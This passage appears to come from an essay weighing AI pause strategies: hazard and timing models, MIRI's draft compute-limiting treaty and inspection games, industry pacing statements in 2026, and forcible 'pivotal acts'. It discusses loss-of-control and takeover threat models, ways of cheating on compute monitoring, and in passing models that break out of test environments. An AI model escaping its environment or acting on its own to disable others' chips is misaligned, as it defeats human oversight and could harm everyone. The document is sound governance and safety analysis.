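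λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model with capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, so faster progress adds more of this second danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from all later models.

The equation implies that a steady slowdown is harmful if nobody learns anything from it. Developers still take the same dangerous steps, and everyone lives with each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's main scenario, limits on research that lengthen the period from 18 to 30 months raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

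That scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to promise that the hazard will never go above about 5% a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the 5% limit. Safety knowledge therefore has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05, which is equivalent to halving the danger 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, safety knowledge would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so the company would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available (4.05 / 0.236). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes,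 30 months would not be enough, and no policy would let the company keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. For a year, the company stops serving customers and developing more capable models, and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original development path, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this work takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety. If research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

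How long a company needs to pause depends on what it does during the pause and afterwards. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company that puts everything into safety during the pause, and 40% of its computing power into safety afterwards, needs to pause for only 7.5 months. If it keeps serving customers throughout the pause and goes back to putting 5% of its computing power into safety afterwards, it needs more than 17 months, and its rival would overtake it before then.

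A pause can also come too late. Another month of waiting reduces the total risk only if it removes more danger from later models than the current model poses during that month. Early on it does, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. But in Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and a pause is useful only if it starts before a point between months 14.8 and 16.7, depending on how much of the company's computing power goes into safety. To keep the hazard below 5% a month, the regulator has to act even earlier, because at full speed the hazard passes that level after 13 months.

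### What the model assumes

Some of Gan's results follow from the form of the equations. A regulator can't promise both strict safety and a short delay without knowing that safety research is at least somewhat productive, and a steady slowdown during which nobody learns anything adds danger. But all the figures in months and percentages depend on assumed parameters. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the rival's one-year delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose other values, including a doubling of computing power every six months and an equal split of the danger between running models and improving them.

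The most important assumption is that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. Gan took the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treated the regulation as a 12-month pause, and worked out how productive research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. The model can't be evidence that a year's pause would work, because Gan built that effect into it.

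It is still useful for working out what a more pessimistic assumption implies. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the minimum of 17.2 months would become 172 months, or more than 14 years. A company with a one-year lead could not wait that long, so its rivals would have to stop too. MIRI's draft international agreement aims to achieve this.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if research achieves nothing during it. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later progresses faster and spends less time at each dangerous level. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If sudden progress is more dangerous than that, as people who worry about such an overhang believe, the pause could increase the risk.

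### Would researchers make good use of the time?

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause. It argues that the theoretical work researchers did before they had powerful models was of little use, and some of it was misleading. Without new models to test their ideas on, researchers might again accept plausible but false theories. If so, r would be barely higher than p, and the argument for a pause would fail at its third premise.

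Researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and models that break out of test environments give them plenty to study. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, as Yudkowsky expects, so research on today's models might miss them. This is a reason to pause later, when researchers have stronger models to study and to use as assistants. Carlsmith particularly wants any pause to allow AI systems to work on alignment, because human researchers are few and slow. A pause that relied on humans alone might have to be much longer.

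Gan compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause. If safety research stays equally productive and its results never go out of date, the best time to pause is immediately, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, it is best to wait until just after month 9. But waiting makes little difference in that case, lowering the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Because a late pause quickly loses its value, starting too early seems safer than starting too late.

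### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to save most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. A patient who will otherwise die soon can reasonably accept a high risk of dying on the operating table.

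Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

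People can delay AI without giving it up. Yudkowsky, who once wanted to build AI as fast as possible, argues in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that people will only get the benefits if they take the time to do the job properly. Bostrom's later models allow for delay, and in most cases the best delay is still less than ten years. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and if it improves very slowly, people die while waiting for little gain. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

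A simplified version of the calculation shows why people disagree so much about the best delay. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence today, and let safety research reduce that risk at a rate g per year. People also face a background danger m per year from everything else. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of reaching a good future is

e^(−mt) × (1 − R e^(−gt)).

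Suppose that waiting reduces the launch risk by a proportion g each year, while the background danger is m per year. The overall chance of survival is highest if the launch happens when its risk has fallen to m/(m + g). If the risk is already below that level, waiting lowers the chance of survival. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is based on the same trade-off. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch rises by a larger percentage each year than the background danger takes away.

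The value of m depends on whose future matters. For people alive today, Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%. For the survival of humanity, m is the annual chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1%.

| Risk if launched today | Annual rate at which research reduces it | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
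| 95% | 50% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 95% | 10% | 16 years | 46 years |
| 95% | 1% | 29 years | 235 years |
| 50% | 50% | 5 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 170 years |

(The formula gives no value to the years people live before the launch, so it makes the waits for people alive today somewhat too short.)

Nobody could enforce a pause for 235 years. But for anyone who cares about future generations, these figures are a reason to continue a pause for as long as it can be enforced and research is still making progress.

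The table also shows that a pessimist who cares only about people alive today can still want to wait for years. Someone who expects a launch to fail has little to lose by delaying it. If there is a 5% chance that a launch would go well, a year's delay at Bostrom's death rate removes 2.5% of that chance, or about an eighth of a percentage point. Research has to improve the odds by only slightly more than that to make the wait worthwhile. Bostrom's argument is much stronger against people who want a long delay but think the risk is moderate or low.

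Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. He uses 0.75%, about the share of people alive today who will die in the next year, which matches Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Their average annual death rate over the rest of their lives is higher because they will grow old, but that matters little for a short pause. Carlsmith concludes that a pause is worth continuing if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and he expects the first few years of research to easily achieve that reduction.

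He also argues that a pause could last too long. Some supporters want to wait until researchers can formally prove that superintelligence is safe, or until nearly every expert agrees that it is. By then, another year of research might reduce the risk from AI by less than the risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war during that year. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. He found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

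### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the online discussion of the paper, he says he would not defend this as the correct view all things considered, though it might be part of a better one. In his introduction to the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse the best timing for humanity's long-term survival, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer.

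Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when the whole human future is at risk. He also doubts that the paper describes what existing people want. If Bostrom is right about their interests, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and very few are. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI development, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is closer to dying of old age than most people in Bostrom's calculation, but he worries more that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

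### Might a pause never end?

If a temporary pause became permanent, humanity would lose the benefits of superintelligence. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause is likely to become permanent. AI progress depends on gradual improvements in computer chips and on huge investment, which in turn depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave and might not come back for a very long time. Wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and so thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

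Politics could also make a pause permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that governments have shown little sign of lifting some existing bans, including one on human genomes. It says there is a considerable chance that a pause would in practice become an indefinite ban on AI.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause would become permanent. She compares it to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people won't forget about it. She also finds it strange to take enormous risks now just so that future people can't make the decision.

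Grace seems right that a permanent stop is unlikely. Even if investors left, chips and algorithms would probably keep improving, so building superintelligence would become cheaper until someone could afford it without an investment boom. A pause may be more likely to end too early, because of secret projects, than to last forever. A collapse in investment could still delay superintelligence by several decades. For someone who is 70 today, that is as bad as a permanent stop, but it matters far less to future generations.

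A pessimist might favor a pause even if it had a high chance of becoming permanent. In the worst case, where never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, a pause that raises the chance of success from 5% to 30% is still worth having unless the chance that it never ends is above 83%. If the pause raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, that limit is about 6%. Wolajacy is writing about a "moderate" risk, so much of the disagreement with pessimists is about how dangerous AI is.

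## Whether an international halt can be agreed and enforced

If the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's technical governance team conclude from these rough estimates that a halt has to cover the whole world. They drafted a treaty of fifteen articles to show what this would involve. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

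### Four possible futures

A halt is one of four futures that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had compared six months earlier. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, and later use them.
- US National Project: the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else.
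- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little interference, roughly as they do now.
- Threat of Sabotage: the great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far.

They rated the danger in each:

| Future | Losing control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
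| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher accept only the halt. They think people will lose control of any superintelligence built soon, so they reject the National Project and Light-Touch. The National Project would also have to stay ahead of its rivals without provoking a war. Sabotage could slow everyone down, but only while each country can see its rivals' projects and act before one of them gains a decisive advantage. That might require so much mutual monitoring that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

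The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements of each future once it has arrived. A campaign for a halt could fail and leave the world in Light-Touch, so the table can't show that a halt is the best thing to attempt. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve. For now they want the Off Switch, which is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes.

### What the treaty would do

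The United States and China would form an executive council that could act only when both agreed. A technical body would count chips, watch training runs and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a reason to join because only members could buy and use AI chips, under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic problem. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

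Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into the training:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

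Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models like those companies had already released by 2025. People could keep using those models but could train them further using at most 10^23 operations.

Under the proposed agreement, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. That many chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000, but Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult for clusters of fewer than 100. New chips are easier to track because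 one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only one Dutch company sells.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so linking chips with slow cables would let owners serve customers but not train anything large. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that can securely report their own activity are probably two to five years away.

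The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview people who used to do the banned research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total, though they dislike restricting research and say it is normally a mistake. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

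A country that suspected another of cheating could request a surprise inspection, and the other would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. In practice, each would rely on its own satellites, spies and informants. The treaty provides for this, and obliges members to offer informants asylum.

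If a government went ahead anyway, whether or not it had signed, members would normally begin with sanctions. They could then escalate to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

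The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, governments can prevent misuse, and a single internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Somebody would have to decide how much expert agreement is enough, and either superpower could block the decision. If leaders came to fear that a secret project was about to succeed, they would also have to choose between keeping the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

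### When small computers become dangerous

The treaty is weakest against better algorithms. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year, so a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in a week without anyone's permission. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

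Recent evidence makes the problem look worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used.

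Suppose one of those models took the full 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would fit under the limit in about four years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take two. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate that would shorten this to little more than a year. A critic objected that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computing power to compensate for poor algorithms, so later models were bound to look efficient by comparison.

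The draft's answer is the ban on research, which the limits on chips would help to enforce. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some ideas also show their full benefit only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient with 10^17. It was projected to be 91 times as efficient at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. Someone with a few hidden chips might overlook an idea like that, and would gain less from using it.

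AI can still progress when chips are scarce, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, which its developers trained in under 2.8 million chip-hours while American export controls kept them from buying the best chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in computing power affects AI progress. They assume that algorithms improve because of investment in computing power, so their model leaves out the runaway many pessimists fear, in which AI improves its own software on the hardware it already has.

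A sudden discovery could also make the treaty ineffective. The transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might get little warning of the next such idea. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how much AI already speeds up research, a treaty signed now would have to restrict some uses of existing models, and a small group with a stolen copy could break that rule on a few unregistered chips.

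The research ban looks like the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, but it would be useful even if some people broke it. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, small clusters would become dangerous after eleven years instead of four.

### Why an agreement can run out of time

Governments must also prefer keeping the agreement to cheating on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each can pause or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on what the other does:

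| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan gets these numbers by valuing a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, which the two countries split equally unless only one develops AI and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, but a country that cheats successfully gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both develop AI and each gets 1.0.

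Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If they expose cheating in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of exposure is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original gap, because about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer. But both countries keep buying chips, and computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's other model. A follower that waits a year before cheating has four times the computing power and catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The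 longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to find a secret project, so they have to search harder, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never holds |
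| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equals and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In Gan's simulations, the risk of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29% if the leading country pauses alone for the 12 months available to it, and to 7% if both countries pause for 24 months. Both figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its development. If the other country continues its own development, the risk after the mutual pause is 79%.

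Nineteen months is much shorter than the decades MIRI wants. But this limit exists only because computing power keeps growing, and MIRI's draft treaty would let the council cap AI chip production. If the stock of chips stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, cheating later would be no faster than cheating earlier. The production cap is optional in the draft, but a long halt would probably depend on it.

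Deterring a cheat is also a weaker goal than stopping one. With a 32% chance of exposure, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% at the start of the pause would require inspections nearly eight times as intensive, and they would cost more than four times what either country gains. Gan has no evidence for the payoffs or the costs, so the months are illustrations rather than predictions.

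In this model, pessimism about alignment makes countries more willing to pause but weakens the threat that enforces the pause. The only punishment for cheating is that the other country resumes the race. If racing carried the 80% risk used in the simulations, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused, and the cheating country would know this. With the simulated risks, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made racing less dangerous and while inspections are still affordable. MIRI's proposed strikes avoid this problem because they punish cheating without requiring anyone to build dangerous AI, but they could start a war.

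But, as Carlsmith argued, a frightened enough government would not want to cheat. If Gan's other numbers stay the same, a government has no reason to cheat once it puts the risk of advancing alone above 34%. Convincing both governments of the danger could therefore help a treaty more than better inspections would.

### How far politics has moved

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an agreement not to build AGI could prevent catastrophe. MIRI now campaigns for such an agreement, and some people building AI have started asking for something similar.

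In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not promise to slow down, and said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

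On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but the slowdown Amodei proposed is much less than a halt.

Since then, the companies have mostly offered openness. Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also said it planned to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps.

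OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the pretraining loss of his company's models, which measures how well they predict text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and that each company cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's record and welcomed the idea, but warned that the measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

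Checking such promises is already difficult when an American company has invited the evaluators in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Carlsmith's worry about secrets reaching China applies to MIRI's treaty, which requires Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs.

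Inspectors would learn less about a company's methods if they looked only at how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies log every job their chips perform and publish the totals. In one of their examples, a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing power. They argue that companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

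American competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would largely avoid the problem.

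Congress has not passed such a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a slowdown, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, after the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027.

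None of these proposals would bind China. The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, but that was an easier promise, since neither had much to gain by breaking it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt.

### Are the companies' statements worth anything?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that it touts a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic.

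That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea. A more serious complaint is that signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice. Statements can still help, though, when each side would slow down only if it expected the others to. In Gan's game, both countries may race even when an agreement would hold, because each expects the other to race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* for a similar reason, to help make it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

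The events of 2026 suggest that pessimists in 2022 underestimated how willing AI companies would be to discuss slowing down. Those events provide much less evidence against Yudkowsky's practical objection that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. A pause of a year or two now seems possible, though still unlikely, and a halt lasting decades seems much less likely.

A long halt could still be a better goal for a pessimist than a short pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of getting a two-year pause that would raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%, and a 2% chance of getting a long halt that would raise it to 40%. Pursuing the pause would then raise the chance of success by an expected 0.5 percentage points, and pursuing the halt by 0.7. Campaigners may not have to choose yet, because both need governments to track chips, train inspectors and learn to verify what a data centre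 is doing. MIRI's staged plan starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state.

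## Pivotal acts: one group ending the danger by itself

A halt would need rival governments to reach an agreement and keep it, perhaps for decades. Someone who thinks that will never happen might hope that one careful group could end the danger by itself. The first group to build a powerful enough AI would use it to take one very large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky calls such an action a "pivotal act" in *AGI Ruin*.

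His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the advanced chips that other developers need. He uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He doesn't recommend it, because the AI would have to work all over the world in conditions nobody could fully predict, and he thinks that would make it needlessly hard to align. He thought every real candidate was politically unacceptable, so he chose an example that he could honestly say he doesn't advocate when people are appalled by it.

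*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, a limited AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers, where they think 10,000 times faster than normal and work on alignment, though they might still fail to solve it. Curing cancer doesn't count, because dangerous AI would still be on its way. Nor does raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, which would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

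The definition is deliberately narrow because researchers are tempted to choose work they know they can finish, such as a paper on self-driving cars and unemployment, and then find some roundabout way it might affect the fate of humanity. But adding a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth the same whether it takes one dramatic act or many dull ones, so a pessimist shouldn't reject useful work because it isn't pivotal.

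According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" caught on around 2020 and 2021, and most people picked up its meaning from context, many without ever reading the definition. They usually argue about the forcible kind, in which one group stops all the others.

### Why it appealed to pessimists

The argument for a forcible pivotal act has three steps:

1. Aligning one AI doesn't make anyone else's AI safe. If a careful company builds a harmless system, a careless one can still build a deadly system six months later.
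2. Persuasion won't stop every developer, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving.
3. The first careful group therefore has to use its AI to stop the others while few of them are close behind.

In 2022, the second step looked strong to many people. In the discussion of *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, one reader thought MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and given up on it. The reader noted that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, though that should have been much easier. The essay's writer replied that people worried about AI had put little effort into banning gain-of-function research, so the lack of a ban was little evidence of what a serious campaign could achieve.

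Pessimists also liked the plan because it seemed to need less alignment. An AI would have to understand nearly everything people value to govern the world well forever, but an AI that did one job and then stopped would only have to do that job without killing everyone. People could then take as long as they needed to solve the rest of the problem.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of aligning a limited system in time, but only a 1% chance of aligning one that could safely run everything. If a pivotal act with the limited system has a 50% chance of working, the chance of survival is 5%, compared with 1% from waiting for the complete solution.

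The limited system would still have to be very powerful. Arbital points out that a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but can't save the world. Yudkowsky argues that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because if people could stop every other developer with a weak AI, or with no AI, they could do it now. An AI that can do it for them has to solve problems that they can't, in situations where it is capable of killing everyone. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down.

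The AI's makers also couldn't train it for this by trial and error, as they might train an AI to play a game, because people would notice the first attempt to disable the world's chips. This is the same problem as Yudkowsky's "first critical try", which he expects developers to fail.

So the plan suits people who expect full alignment to fail but think a limited version has a decent chance. If the limited version has only a 1% chance, the plan is worth at most half a percentage point, and switching on a misaligned system to carry it out could kill everyone sooner. Even a clever enough AI might not be sufficient, because the group might also need factories, money and months of unnoticed work, and its own government could seize the system at any point.

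Another response is that the careful group doesn't have to stop anyone. A reader of Andrew Critch's critique of pivotal acts suggested that the group could instead use its lead to protect people, for example by producing vaccines quickly and threatening to retaliate against any AI that attacked. But the reader later noticed that careless competitors might overtake a group that spends time on safety. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack, and also on how quickly AI improves. If Christiano is right that AI will speed up alignment research long before it can overpower people, the careful group may have less need for one dramatic act.

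### What the intention does before the act

Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that even if the first group to build AGI makes it safe, someone else will eventually build an unsafe one if the world allows it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he rejects the conclusion that the first group should therefore attack the others. He had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious.

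His main objection is that planning such an act does damage long before anyone can carry it out. A company that plans to disable its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. These employees will find it hard to cooperate with other organisations, and as the company grows they will start to distrust one another. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

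Employees also change jobs, so competitors will hear about the plan and have reason to fear an attack, and perhaps to fear for their own safety if it goes wrong. Each company will want to act first, and will take more risks because it is in a hurry.

These harms are easy to underestimate because they occur even if the act never happens. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of building AGI first, a 10% chance of aligning it well enough if it does, and a 50% chance that the act then works. The plan adds at most one percentage point to the chance of survival. If the company's intentions make its competitors careless enough to lower that chance by two points, the plan does more harm than good.

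One reader of Critch's follow-up essay thought that a company's intentions hardly matter, because once it has an aligned AI, it can ask the AI whether a pivotal act is wise, and a good enough adviser will talk it out of a bad one. But that doesn't help with the fear and haste in the years before the AI exists. It also assumes that people can trust the AI's advice on such an important decision, which requires much more alignment than having it carry out a single narrow task.

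Critch thinks humanity should develop some means of shutting down dangerous AI in an emergency, preferably one that disables hardware without hurting anybody, but that AI companies should not be the ones to plan it. A company will probably discover alarming abilities in its models before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders with no stake in the race, who can help bring in regulation.

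The events of 2026 partly support him, since company leaders now ask governments for help after their own models did alarming things. But such evidence is useful only if people act on it in time, and Congress has not yet passed a law that could stop a dangerous project.

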